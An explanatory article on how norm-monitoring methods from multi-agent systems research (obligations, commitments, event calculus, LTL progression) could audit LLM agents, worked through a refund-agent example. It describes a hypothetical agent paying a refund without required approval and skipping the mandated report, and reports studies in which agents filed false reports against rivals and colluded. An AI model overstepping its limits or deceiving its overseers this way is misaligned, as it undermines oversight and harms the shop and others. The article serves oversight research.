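# Runtime norm monitoring: can methods from multi-agent systems audit language-model agents?

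## What is norm monitoring, and why apply it to language-model agents?

Norm monitoring means checking whether agents follow the rules that apply to them. Researchers on multi-agent systems have worked on it since the 1990s. In a multi-agent system, several autonomous programs, people or organisations, called agents, interact. Examples include the firms in a supply chain and the bidding programs in an online auction. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that a software agent should have, according to the classic literature: it acts without anyone steering it directly, responds to changes in its surroundings, takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, and can interact with other agents.

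A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids some behaviour and that an agent can break. A speed limit is a norm because drivers can exceed it. An agent violates a norm when it does something forbidden or misses the deadline for an obligation. Researchers detect violations with a monitor, a program that reads the ordered record of events in the system (the trace) and returns one of three verdicts on each norm: satisfied, violated or undecided. Verdicts are often undecided while a system is running, because agents still have time to meet obligations that aren't yet due.

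An LLM agent is a large language model that acts over many steps by calling tools and sending messages. The developer describes the available tools, such as a web search, a database query or a payment function, to the model in ordinary language. To call a tool, the model produces a short structured record with the tool's name and the values to use. A surrounding program executes the call and returns the result to the model as text, and the model continues from there. The agent's trace therefore mixes tool calls, which have a fixed format, with free-text messages.

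### The refund agent

Suppose that an online shop uses an LLM agent to handle returned goods. The agent can write to customers, and it has a tool that pays refunds. The shop sets three rules:

1. The agent may pay a refund above $500 only after a supervisor approves that refund.
2. The agent must pay a promised refund within five days of the parcel's return.
3. If the agent pays a refund without the required approval, it must report the payment to finance within 24 hours.

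One customer's case then produces this trace:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The agent writes to the customer: "send it back and we will refund your $620" |
| Day 3 | The parcel arrives |
| Day 4, 14:00 | The agent pays $620, with no approval from a supervisor |
| Day 5, 14:00 | 24 hours have passed since the payment, and finance has received no report |

The agent keeps its promise by sending the money on day 4, before the day 8 deadline under rule 2. But it breaks rule 1 when it pays, and it breaks rule 3 a day later by doing nothing. The customer would call this good service, and a check of the outcome alone, meaning whether the right person got the right amount in time, would miss both violations.

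Rule 2 concerns a commitment, which is a promise by one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor, to bring something about if a condition holds. Here the debtor is the refund agent, acting for the shop, the creditor is the customer, and the condition is the return of the parcel. Rule 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force because another norm has been violated; the agent has this obligation to finance only because it did not wait for approval.

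### Judging agents by what they do

None of the verdicts on the refund agent depends on what the agent believed or wanted. The field came to this position in the 1990s, when researchers were designing standard languages for exchanging messages between agents from different makers. They tended to define a message's meaning by the sender's state of mind. For instance, an agent could properly inform another of a fact only if it believed the fact itself. No outsider can check a requirement like that. Many programs have no identifiable component that represents a belief, and the owner of one that does has no reason to let a competitor inspect it. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that the beliefs and intentions of autonomous agents with different designs "cannot be uniformly determined", and looked for the meaning of messages in their public, social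 effect. Auctions already work this way, since the winning bidder owes the price whatever they privately meant by raising a hand.

The objection is strongest in open systems, which d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues describe as systems where different people build the agents, in different languages and architectures, to represent different parties. A buyer cannot demand the source code of the seller's agent and would be unwise to rely on the seller's account of it, but both parties can see the offers and payments that pass between their agents.

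Someone who audits an LLM agent is in much the same position. The shop probably rents its model from a company that keeps the internals private. Even with full access, the shop would not find rule 1 written anywhere inside, because the model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights. Bădică and colleagues call it a black box for this reason. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor who has that text should read it, but it is weak evidence of good behaviour. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated competing agents that could report one another for breaking norms, and found that some filed false reports to get rid of rivals. Some of these agents stated this motive in their written reasoning. Ye and Steinhardt treat the number that did as an underestimate of how many had the motive, since an agent need not write down its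 strategy.

Under the external view, a monitor cannot check a rule such as "do not intend to mislead customers" against a trace, because an intention is not an event. The shop would have to restate it as a rule about what the agent may write, and the restated rule will miss some deceptions and flag some honest mistakes.

### Blocking, sanctioning, auditing

A shop that wants agents to obey rule 1 could build the payment tool so that it blocks any refund above $500 without a supervisor's approval on file. Researchers call making a violation impossible in this way regimentation. With enforcement by sanction, the shop could instead leave the agent able to issue such refunds, watch for unapproved ones, and impose a penalty when it finds one.

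Regimentation is often the obvious choice for a rule about money, but it works by blocking acts, and an agent breaks rules 2 and 3 by omission. Blocking the payment tool cannot make the agent write to finance. The shop could have another program send the report automatically, but then the duty would no longer rest with the agent. Regimentation also leaves no room for justified exceptions. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of a man who speeds to get his partner to hospital before she gives birth, which everyone accepts. In their view, the importance of a norm shows when people decide to violate it, and a system of hard constraints misses this. The shop's equivalent might be a refund that falls due tonight when no supervisor is available to approve it. If the tool blocks every unapproved refund, rule 3 never comes into force, so the rule makes sense only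 in a shop that allows for such cases.

Sanctions work through incentives, which Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, express in the notation of game theory. Let uᵢ(a) be the payoff to agent i when the agents together take the actions a, and let Sᵢ(a) be the sanction that an institution imposes on agent i for breaking its rules. The agent's payoff under the institution is then

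uᵢ′(a) = uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a).

If the sanction S is larger than the most any agent could gain by deviating from the desired behaviour, no agent gains by deviating alone, and the desired behaviour becomes an equilibrium. This assumes that every deviation is sanctioned. If the monitor catches only a fraction p of violations, the expected sanction falls to pS, so S must exceed the gain divided by p. A monitor that catches one violation in five therefore needs penalties more than five times as large as the gain. False alarms would also weaken the incentive, since an agent that is penalised anyway has less reason to comply. Whether a language model responds to penalties as a payoff-maximiser would is an empirical question.

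Monitoring, in the strict sense, happens during the run, while an audit checks a recorded trace afterwards. Both can use the same rules and even the same program, but they give verdicts at different times. At 14:01 on day 4, a monitor would return "satisfied" for rule 2, "violated" for rule 1 and "undecided" for rule 3, and someone would still have almost a full day to send the report. An auditor who opens the file at the end of the month finds two violations, too late to prevent either. But the auditor has more time, and can spend an hour on an ambiguous message or ask the supervisor whether an approval was given but not recorded.

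### From social laws to explicit norms

The first well-known work in this line had no monitors. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) was motivated by a plan to fill a building at Stanford with 100 or so mobile robots, each programmed separately by members of the department. No single programmer could manage all the possible interactions, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would have time for little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a "social law" that the designers fix in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. For robots on a grid of n by n points, they proved that a law sending every robot round the same snaking route prevents all collisions and brings each robot to its goal in a number of steps that grows no faster than n². Under this law, a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a nearby point, so they also designed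 a more flexible law that allows much more direct routes for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. These guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed this, so their theory included no way to detect violations.

Researchers developed electronic institutions from about 2000 for participants whom nobody could trust to that degree. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes them as defining "the rules of the game in agent societies", meaning what agents may and may not do, and in what circumstances. A designer divides the interaction into roles and scenes and lists the messages that each role may send in each scene. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented software that could run any institution specified in this way, mediating between the agents and enforcing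 the rules as they interacted. Much of this was regimentation. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) criticised existing systems for relying mostly on constraints and so severely limiting the agents' autonomy.

Other researchers expanded the monitor's role. In work on commitments, Singh and others replaced fixed sequences of permitted messages with a running record of who has promised what to whom, which any observer of the messages can keep. In the field of normative multi-agent systems, which formed from the mid-2000s, researchers represented norms as explicit objects that software can store, reason about and revise. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the paper by Pierucci and colleagues with the same main title, reviews this history and identifies monitoring as its persistent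 technical bottleneck. In an open system, the monitor sees only part of what happens and may miss violations.

### The case for carrying the methods over

Dignum and Dignum argue that developers of LLM agents have largely ignored this work, and concede that their own community communicated it poorly. They worry first that LLM agents are unpredictable. An agent asked to book flights to a conference might choose a flight home after the last session, then respond to the same request next time with a flight on the morning of the last day because it was on sale. They argue that a bad action like this can be worse than no action, since other agents may build on it and the user may not notice until many steps later, when much has to be undone. Requests in natural language can also be ambiguous. Suppose a man who wants to avoid a visitor has his assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor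 arrives. He wants an answer only if the host's assistant already has one on record, but an LLM agent might try to help by asking the visitor and mentioning who wanted to know. Older agent languages had separate message types for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find out. Dignum and Dignum would therefore keep a traditional agent in charge, have a language model carry out particular steps, and have the agent check the results. Theirs is a position paper, and it doesn't test these examples.

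Pierucci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from AI safety. They doubt that training alone can guarantee good conduct in an agent under pressure, so they want constraints that stay outside the model and depend only on what others can observe. They borrow a scheme from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who broke institutional statements into who must do what, under which conditions, and "or else" what. An instruction in a prompt usually lacks the "or else", the penalty for breaking it. They propose adding a "governance graph", a public chart of standings such as active, warned, fined and suspended, in which observed behaviour moves an agent between standings. Because the graph doesn't refer to an agent's internal workings, it could govern both a language model and a rule-based program. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in simulated markets, where the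 graph reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not reliably do so.

Ye and Steinhardt also show that a model can break a norm even when its prompt tells it to comply, for reasons its deployer may know nothing about. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice or insecure code, then placed them in simulated settings with norms in their prompts, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. These models broke the norms substantially more often than models fine-tuned on good advice and secure code, although both had the same instruction to comply. Because the experimenters corrupted the models on purpose, the result doesn't estimate how often an ordinary refund agent would misbehave.

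LLM agents are less predictable than older agents, and this difference is an argument for monitoring them. Engineers need a specification of how a program behaves to verify it before release, and nobody has one for a large language model. A monitor needs only the rules and the trace.

The harder difference is that LLM agents work in natural language. In older systems, rules were formulas over a fixed vocabulary, such as one stating that an agent that enters the park has an obligation to pay the fee. An LLM agent's rules are sentences in a prompt, which may tell it to respect privacy and be polite. Bădică and colleagues consider it practically impossible to know how the model interprets such words. The events to be monitored have changed too. In an older system, an agent that wanted a price sent a message with the label "request" and a standard code for the item. An LLM agent can write "Find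 out how much item 66A costs!" or phrase the request in any number of other ways.

Tool calls soften the problem, because a payment of $620 still reaches the monitor as a structured record with the amount in a named field. The day 1 message has no such field, so a person or program must decide that "send it back and we will refund your $620" is a promise. Deciding which logical events a message or tool call amounts to is called grounding. Formal message types like those Dignum and Dignum recommend would help between two agents, but the shop's customers read and write ordinary English. If the monitor misses the promise, it never starts the five-day clock of rule 2. It could also mistake "we usually refund within the week" for a promise and hold the shop to a deadline it never agreed to.

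## How are obligations and commitments written down and tracked?

Before a program can check the refund agent's rules, someone has to write each rule so that a monitor can tell when it starts to apply, what would satisfy or break it, and when it stops. Researchers usually do this with a short record. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2013), in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, write a conditional obligation as

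(cond, O(φ), d, san),

where cond is the condition that activates the norm, φ is what the agent must bring about, d is the deadline, and san is the sanction for a violation. A conditional prohibition has P(φ) in the second place, and φ is then what the agent must not bring about. The refund agent's rules fit this form, although the shop has named no sanctions and the last field stays empty:

| Rule | Condition | Required or forbidden | Deadline |
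|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A refund above $500 is under discussion | Forbidden: paying it | A supervisor approves it |
| 2 | The agent has promised a refund and the parcel is back | Required: paying it | Five days after the parcel's return |
| 3 | The agent has paid a refund without the required approval | Required: reporting it to finance | 24 hours after the payment |

Rule 1 is worded as a permission ("may pay"), but an agent cannot violate a permission. The framework in *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) uses permissions only indirectly, for example to establish that no prohibition applies. A monitor needs the implied prohibition that the agent must not pay until a supervisor approves. The "deadline" of a prohibition is the event that lifts it.

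An agent obeys an active obligation if φ comes true before the deadline, and violates it if the deadline comes first. For a prohibition it is the other way round. Alechina and colleagues define a violated obligation by a formula that has to be true at the moment of violation:

d ∧ ¬φ ∧ (cond ∨ ((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d))).

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", and S stands for "since". In words, the deadline d has arrived, φ is still false, and the condition came true either now or earlier, with neither φ nor d true in between.

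The formula refers to past states because the present state alone doesn't show whether a norm has been violated. At 14:00 on day 5, finance has no report about the $620. That is a violation if the agent paid without approval a day earlier, but not otherwise. An active norm also stays in force after its condition stops holding. For example, the shop still owes the refund if the warehouse sends the returned parcel on to the manufacturer.

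The sanction field covers both blocking violations and punishing them. One special sanction marks a norm as regimented, and the model excludes as impossible any course of events that would incur it. The other sanctions work like fines and use up the agent's resources. Alechina and colleagues wanted designers to be able to check whether an agent can reach a given goal without incurring more than a given set of sanctions. The shop might check whether its agent can always pay within five days without breaking rule 1, which it can't do if every supervisor is on holiday that week.

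### The life of a norm instance

Rule 2 creates a separate duty for every promised refund. Researchers call each duty a norm instance. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) gives the example of drivers who enter a limited-traffic area and must then pay €6 within 24 hours. The obligation begins only when a driver enters, so the monitor has to store the time of entry to calculate the payment deadline.

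An instance passes through some of these states:

| State | Meaning | Rule 2 for the $620 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | The condition has not come true | The parcel has not arrived |
| Active | The condition has come true and the agent still has time | The parcel is back and the agent has not yet paid |
| Fulfilled | The agent did what was required in time | The agent pays on day 4 |
| Violated | The deadline came first | Day 8 passes without a payment |
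| Expired | The duty lapsed before the agent fulfilled or violated it | The customer takes the parcel back before the shop pays |

An obligation needs a separate condition for when it expires. In *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2015) gave this condition its own field in their norm language, còir. In their example, a coalition of drones, helicopters and boats guards a restricted area at sea. When an unauthorised boat enters, a member of the coalition must intercept it within three time steps, but the duty lapses if the boat leaves.

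The names of the states vary between systems. *Run-time Verification of MSMAS Norms Using Event Calculus* (Elakehal, Montali and Padget, 2014) uses three: pending, satisfied and violated. In *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), an obligation is "expired" when it is no longer enforceable because its deadline has passed, and an obligation with no deadline never counts as violated.

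Systems also differ on whether a duty survives its violation. In Alechina and colleagues' work, a violated norm lapses immediately unless its condition activates it again. The e-health framework also allows obligations that remain in force after a violation. The shop surely wants rule 3 to work this way, since finance needs to know about the payment on day 6 as much as on day 5. The same framework separates obligations that an agent can fulfil early from those it can't. If the refund agent warns finance at 13:50 on day 4 that it is about to pay without approval, someone must already have decided whether the warning counts as the report.

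Rule 3 needs one more device because it applies only when another rule has been violated. Gasparini and colleagues' monitor adds each violation to its database of facts, where the conditions of other norms can refer to it. For instance, if nobody intercepts the boat in time, the violation activates a duty to report to headquarters within three further time steps. On each pass, the monitor closes expired and fulfilled instances, then looks for violations, then for new activations. It may have to repeat the pass, because an agent can be in breach of a new instance from the moment it begins. This is a simple way to track contrary-to-duty obligations, which cause well-known puzzles in some logics.

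Filling in the fields correctly is harder. Gasparini and colleagues tried to write a norm requiring that exactly one member of the coalition intercept each boat. They tested it with a model checker, a program that searches the possible runs of a system for one that breaks a stated property. The checker found a run in which one member began to intercept a boat, which fulfilled and closed the obligation, and a second member then joined in without any violation. To express the intended meaning, they needed an obligation that some member intercept the boat and a separate prohibition on more than one doing so.

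### Commitments and what can happen to them

Half of rule 2's condition is a commitment, which the agent makes in conversation. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent),

where the antecedent is the condition and the consequent is the promised result. When a seller called Bookie offers Alice the book *Beating the Odds* for $12, the offer becomes C(Bookie, Alice, $12, BeatingtheOdds). The refund agent's message on day 1 becomes

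C(refund agent, customer, parcel returned, $620 refunded).

Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of lecture slides, lists seven operations on a commitment:

| Operation | Who or what brings it about | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The commitment begins | The agent promises a refund |
| Detach | The condition comes true | The commitment becomes unconditional | The parcel arrives |
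| Discharge | The promised result comes true | The commitment ends, kept | The agent pays |
| Cancel | The debtor | The commitment ends, withdrawn | The agent takes back its offer |
| Release | The creditor | The commitment ends, neither kept nor broken | The customer no longer wants the money |
| Delegate | The debtor | Someone else becomes the debtor | A payment firm takes over the refund |
| Assign | The creditor | Someone else becomes the creditor | The customer asks the shop to pay her sister |

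Some of these operations are open to dispute. Yolum and Singh's *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus* (2003) defines delegation as cancelling the old commitment and creating one with a new debtor, which frees the first debtor. In Singh's later slides, the first debtor remains ultimately responsible. If the shop delegates its commitment to the payment firm and the firm goes bankrupt, the customer has a claim on the shop only under the later definition.

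A debtor who could cancel at will would not really have promised anything. Yolum and Singh expect a cancellation to create a new commitment as compensation. Timing can also cause disputes, for example if the agent withdraws its offer while the parcel is in the post. Chopra and Singh analyse the same conflict in a case where Alice's payment crosses with Bookie's cancellation of the offer. Alice concludes that Bookie owes her a book, and Bookie concludes that her money came too late. Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer either view, so the parties have to agree beforehand whether a cancellation or a fulfilled condition takes priority.

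Yolum and Singh call a commitment persistent if the agent that made it can never discharge it. For example, a merchant who commits to always honour returns remains bound after honouring one. A monitor can still detect a breach as soon as it occurs.

### How a promise differs from a rule

The shop's management wrote rule 1, but the refund agent created its commitment to the customer by sending a message. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) holds that a debtor can create a commitment alone, by saying the right thing in the right circumstances. A debtor who posts a letter offering a student a research assistantship is committed from that moment, even if she takes some time to reply. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi had proposed a stricter account, in which the creditor must want the promised result and accept the commitment. Some current designs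 also require acceptance. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a request is only a proposal until the other party accepts the same version of it. Singh's account suits the refund case better, because the customer posts the parcel without ever writing back to accept the offer.

A commitment is also owed to somebody. Singh explains the impersonal "ought" of traditional logics as a special case, a commitment that a member of a group owes to the whole group. The member can't cancel, delegate or assign it, and only the group can release the member from it. Rule 1 is such a commitment, with the shop as the group, so a customer who writes "please don't wait for your supervisor" doesn't change it. The agent owes the $620 to the customer, who can release the agent from that commitment with one sentence.

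The agent therefore has to know who is speaking. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examines promises that an agent makes in a group chat, where a colleague may be entitled to cancel one promise but not another. If the agent has promised to book something for Alice and a colleague reports that she no longer needs it, the report is only evidence of what Alice wants, and the agent should ask her. In fifteen test situations, every simpler rule of thumb fails in at least one case that the creditor rule handles correctly. The refund agent would face the same problem if the warehouse told it that the customer had changed her mind.

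The shop's rule 2 sets a five-day deadline for the agent's promise. The agent's message on day 1 contains no date, and a promise without a deadline can stay open forever without being violated. Singh regards norms generally as commitments about commitments, which a society or organisation lays down to govern the particular promises its members make.

### The event calculus

A monitor has to keep all this up to date as events come in. Many researchers use the event calculus for the purpose, a logic of events and their effects that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world by facts that can change over time, called fluents, such as "the refund agent owes the customer $620". Events start fluents and end them. The main expressions are:

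- Happens(e, t): event e happens at time t.
- Initiates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, it starts fluent f.
- Terminates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, it ends f.
- HoldsAt(f, t): f is true at t.
- Clipped(t₁, f, t₂): some event ends f between t₁ and t₂.

Yolum and Singh use a version whose core comes down to three axioms, if events take no time:

1. HoldsAt(f, t₂) if Happens(e, t₁), Initiates(e, f, t₁), t₁ < t₂ and not Clipped(t₁, f, t₂).
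2. HoldsAt(f, t) if f was true at the start and not Clipped(0, f, t).
3. Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) if and only if, for some event e and some time t between t₁ and t₂, Happens(e, t) and Terminates(e, f, t).

Two further axioms do the same for fluents that are false. Together, the axioms ensure that a fluent made true by one event stays true until another event makes it false.

Without such a principle, the shop would have to state separately that the $620 debt survives every irrelevant event, such as the arrival of somebody else's parcel or a change of web page. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, point out that it matters in legal reasoning, where paying a fine should settle that fine and leave the person's other contracts unchanged. They work in a related logic and show that an obligation produced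 by an action continues until something explicitly stops it.

Yolum and Singh treat commitments as fluents, so the operations become rules for starting and ending them. If a conditional commitment holds and an event makes its condition true, the event ends the conditional commitment and starts an unconditional one. An event that brings about the promised result ends the commitment. If the result comes before the condition is met, as when the agent refunds the customer before the parcel arrives, the conditional commitment ends and nobody owes anything further under it.

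Their axioms contain no deadlines, and they detect a broken promise by looking for unconditional commitments still open when the interaction ends. The refund agent's deadlines must be checked during the run, so the passing of time must itself be able to change a fluent. Elakehal and colleagues add a rule that moves an instance from pending to violated once its maximum delay has passed. Any event with a late enough time stamp can trigger the change. If no event follows the deadline, the instance stays pending, so a monitor of a quiet system needs a regular clock signal.

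### The refund trace, day by day

The shop has to add a few rules of its own. The promise starts the conditional commitment and, because the sum is above $500, the ban on paying it without approval. A payment makes "refunded" true. If "approved" is false when the agent pays, the payment also starts two further fluents, "rule 1 violated" and "report due". The trace then gives these results:

| Time | Event | What starts | What ends | Open afterwards |
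|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The agent promises $620 if the customer returns the parcel | Conditional commitment to the customer (created); ban on paying without approval (rule 1 active) | Nothing | The commitment, with no due date yet; the ban |
| Day 2 | None | Nothing | Nothing | The same |
| Day 3 | The parcel arrives | Unconditional commitment to pay $620 (detached; rule 2 active) | The conditional commitment | $620, owed to the customer by day 8; the ban |
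| Day 4, 14:00 | The agent pays $620 without approval | Rule 1 violated; duty to report (rule 3 active) | The commitment (discharged; rule 2 fulfilled); the ban | A report, owed to finance by 14:00 on day 5 |
| Day 5, 14:00 | 24 hours have passed without a report | Rule 3 violated | Nothing, if the duty survives its violation | An overdue report to finance |

Each entry follows from the axioms. To check whether the agent still owes the refund at 13:00 on day 4, the monitor looks for an event that started the debt and finds the parcel's arrival on day 3. It then looks for an event that ended the debt between those two times, finds none, and concludes that the debt holds. At 15:00 the same search finds the 14:00 payment, so the debt no longer holds. The deadline under rule 2 has no effect on day 8 because the debt has already ended.

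The monitor reports a violation of rule 1 because no event in the trace made "approved" true, and Yolum and Singh's method assumes that whatever it cannot derive is false. If a supervisor approved the refund by telephone and nobody recorded the call, the report is wrong.

### What an auditor can look up

An auditor with only a list of forbidden actions could find the payment on day 4 but not the missing report, because failing to report is an omission. With the table's last column, the auditor can see at 15:00 on day 4 that the refund agent still owes finance a report by 14:00 the next day. Naming the creditor also helps, because the auditor then knows who can confirm that the report arrived or agree to do without it.

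For a shop with thousands of returns, these questions become database queries. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, present a language for commitments that translates into such queries. In its notation, the refund commitment would look roughly like this:

```
commitment ReturnRefund agent to customer
  create    Promise
  detach    Return
  discharge Refund [ , Return + 5]
            where paid >= promised
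```

The bracket requires the refund to happen within five days of the return. A query for violated commitments then selects every promise with a matching return but no matching refund in that time. A commitment expires if the customer can no longer meet its condition, for example because they did not take up a ten-day offer in time. Chopra and Singh also allow one commitment to depend on the violation of another. In one of their examples, a merchant that fails to ship on time must refund 110% of the price. *Azorus* (2025), a system for programming agents, works out the same five events (created, detached, discharged, expired and violated) from the messages an agent has sent and received.

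If a customer returns two identical items and the shop pays $620 once, a careless query could match that payment to both promises and mark both as kept. Chopra and Singh therefore link events by identifiers, such as the order number. They also restrict how a designer may write a commitment, so that every commitment can eventually either expire or count as violated. This protects an auditor against duties that stay open forever because somebody forgot a deadline. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) lists the Cupid compiler as a beta version and Azorus as an alpha, so the software is still at an early stage.

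An auditor can also use the record of open duties to spot a risk before anyone has broken a rule. Yolum and Singh compare two ways to sell software. In both, the merchant delivers the software in encrypted form, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt with the key, but the order differs. If the merchant delivers first, the delivery commits the merchant to sending the receipt once the customer pays. If the customer pays first, without any offer from the merchant, the merchant owes nothing. Both sales can end well, and neither contains a forbidden action, but an auditor who checks the second sale just after the payment will see that the customer has paid and is owed nothing.

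## How does a monitor decide that a rule has been broken?

The event calculus required the shop to specify which events start and end each of the refund agent's duties. With a temporal logic, the shop writes only the rule, and a general procedure works out the verdict. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to specify how programs should behave.

LTL treats a run as a sequence of steps. At each step some propositions are true and the rest are false. One proposition might be "the agent pays the $620". Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→), and with operators that refer to later steps:

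| Formula | Reading | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next φ | φ is true at the following step |
| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later step |
| □φ | always φ | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true now and forever |

For the $620 refund, rule 1 becomes

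¬pay W approve,

or "no payment until approval". Here "pay" means that the agent pays the $620, and "approve" means that a supervisor approves the payment. As Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compliance*, explain, the weak version drops the requirement that ψ must eventually come true. With the ordinary "until", rule 1 would also require a supervisor to approve the refund sooner or later, even if the customer decided to keep the goods.

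The shop also has to decide what counts as a step. If a step were a whole day, a payment at 14:00 and an approval at 16:00 would fall in the same step, and the formula would be true even though the payment came first. For rule 1, each event therefore needs its own step.

### Three verdicts

The truth of an LTL formula depends on an infinite run, but a monitor only ever sees the beginning of one. On day 2, the refund agent hasn't paid and no supervisor has approved anything, so rule 1 could still go either way. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts by looking at every way the trace could continue:

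- Satisfied: every continuation makes the formula true.
- Violated: every continuation makes it false.
- Undecided: some continuations make it true and others make it false.

They had proposed the scheme in *Monitoring of real-time properties* in 2006, and argue that a monitor with only two verdicts gives misleading results. One of their examples has almost the same form as rule 1. A C++ program sets up some objects before its main routine starts, in an order that the language doesn't define. A thread that starts too early may rely on a lock that doesn't exist yet, so the rule is that no thread may start until initialisation has finished. The monitor should raise an alarm if a thread starts first, report success if initialisation finishes first, and return "undecided" until one of these happens.

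A monitor with only two verdicts has to report "satisfied" or "violated" even when later events could change the answer. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008) reviews several versions of LTL for finite traces. In one of them, "eventually φ" is false if φ hasn't happened by the end of the trace. A monitor using this version would report on day 3 that the shop had broken a promise to pay eventually, then withdraw the report on day 4. With three verdicts, "satisfied" and "violated" are both final, and the monitor can stop as soon as it reaches either.

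A monitor of rule 1 gives the same verdicts with either kind of "until". An approval that hasn't come yet might still come, so both versions of the rule stay undecided until the agent pays or a supervisor approves.

### Progression

A monitor can't list all the possible continuations, so it needs a shortcut. One is progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use it to monitor LLM agents, in an algorithm called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). If prg(φ) stands for the formula φ after progression through the current step, the rules are:

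- prg(p) = True if the proposition p is true at this step, and False if it isn't.
- prg(¬φ) = ¬prg(φ).
- prg(φ ∧ ψ) = prg(φ) ∧ prg(ψ), and likewise for ∨.
- prg(○φ) = φ.
- prg(□φ) = prg(φ) ∧ □φ.
- prg(◇φ) = prg(φ) ∨ ◇φ.
- prg(φ U ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)), and likewise for W.

The rule for "until" works because φ U ψ can be true in only two ways. Either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ U ψ is true from the next step on. After each rewriting, the monitor simplifies the result. For example, "True ∧ φ" and "False ∨ φ" both become φ. The verdict is "satisfied" if the formula simplifies to True and "violated" if it simplifies to False.

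Rule 1 goes through the refund trace as follows:

| Time | Event | Rewritten formula | After simplifying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The agent promises the refund | False ∨ (True ∧ (¬pay W approve)) | ¬pay W approve | Undecided |
| Day 3 | The parcel arrives | False ∨ (True ∧ (¬pay W approve)) | ¬pay W approve | Undecided |
| Day 4, 14:00 | The agent pays $620 | False ∨ (False ∧ (¬pay W approve)) | False | Violated |
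| Day 5, 14:00 | 24 hours have passed without a report | False | False | Violated |

In each of the first three rows, the first "False" means that no approval has been given, and the value after it shows whether the agent has held back from paying. Nothing relevant to the rule happens on days 1 and 3, so the whole rule remains to be checked against the rest of the trace. If a supervisor had approved the refund on the morning of day 4, the formula would have become True at that step, and the payment at 14:00 could not have changed it. An approval at 15:00 would have come too late, because the payment had already made the formula False.

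### A rule that no trace can break

Suppose the shop had left the deadline out of rule 2 and written only that if the parcel arrives, the refund is eventually paid:

□(parcel → ◇refund).

On day 1 no parcel arrives, and the formula stays the same. On day 3 it becomes

◇refund ∧ □(parcel → ◇refund),

which is the refund the agent now owes plus the standing rule for future parcels. The payment on day 4 removes the first part.

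If the agent never paid, ◇refund would stay in the formula and never become False. Any finite trace can be continued with a payment, so the monitor would still return "undecided" after three years. It can never return "satisfied" either, because another parcel might arrive and never be refunded. Bauer and colleagues give the same analysis of the rule that every request is eventually acknowledged, and note that such rules often arise in practice.

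The five-day limit repairs the rule, but LTL has no direct way to state it. Chesani and colleagues describe LTL as qualitative, meaning that its operators express the order of events and not the time between them. With one step per day, though, the shop can count steps. Let R₀ be "refund" and let Rₖ be "refund ∨ ○Rₖ₋₁", so that Rₖ means "the agent pays within k days". The rule is now

□(parcel → R₅).

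If the agent did nothing after the parcel came back, the duty would count down like this:

| Day | What the agent still owes after that day | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the parcel arrives) | R₄ | Undecided |
| 4 | R₃ | Undecided |
| 5 | R₂ | Undecided |
| 6 | R₁ | Undecided |
| 7 | R₀ | Undecided |
| 8 | False | Violated |

In the actual trace, the payment on day 4 turns R₄ into True, and only the standing rule remains.

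Daily steps are too coarse for rule 1, as the late approval showed. To use one trace for both rules, the shop can have a clock add the deadline to the trace as a separate event. Once the parcel is back, rule 2 requires "¬deadline U refund", which has nearly the same form as rule 1 and becomes False if the deadline comes before the refund. Some other logics can measure time directly, without this workaround.

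### Which rules a monitor can decide

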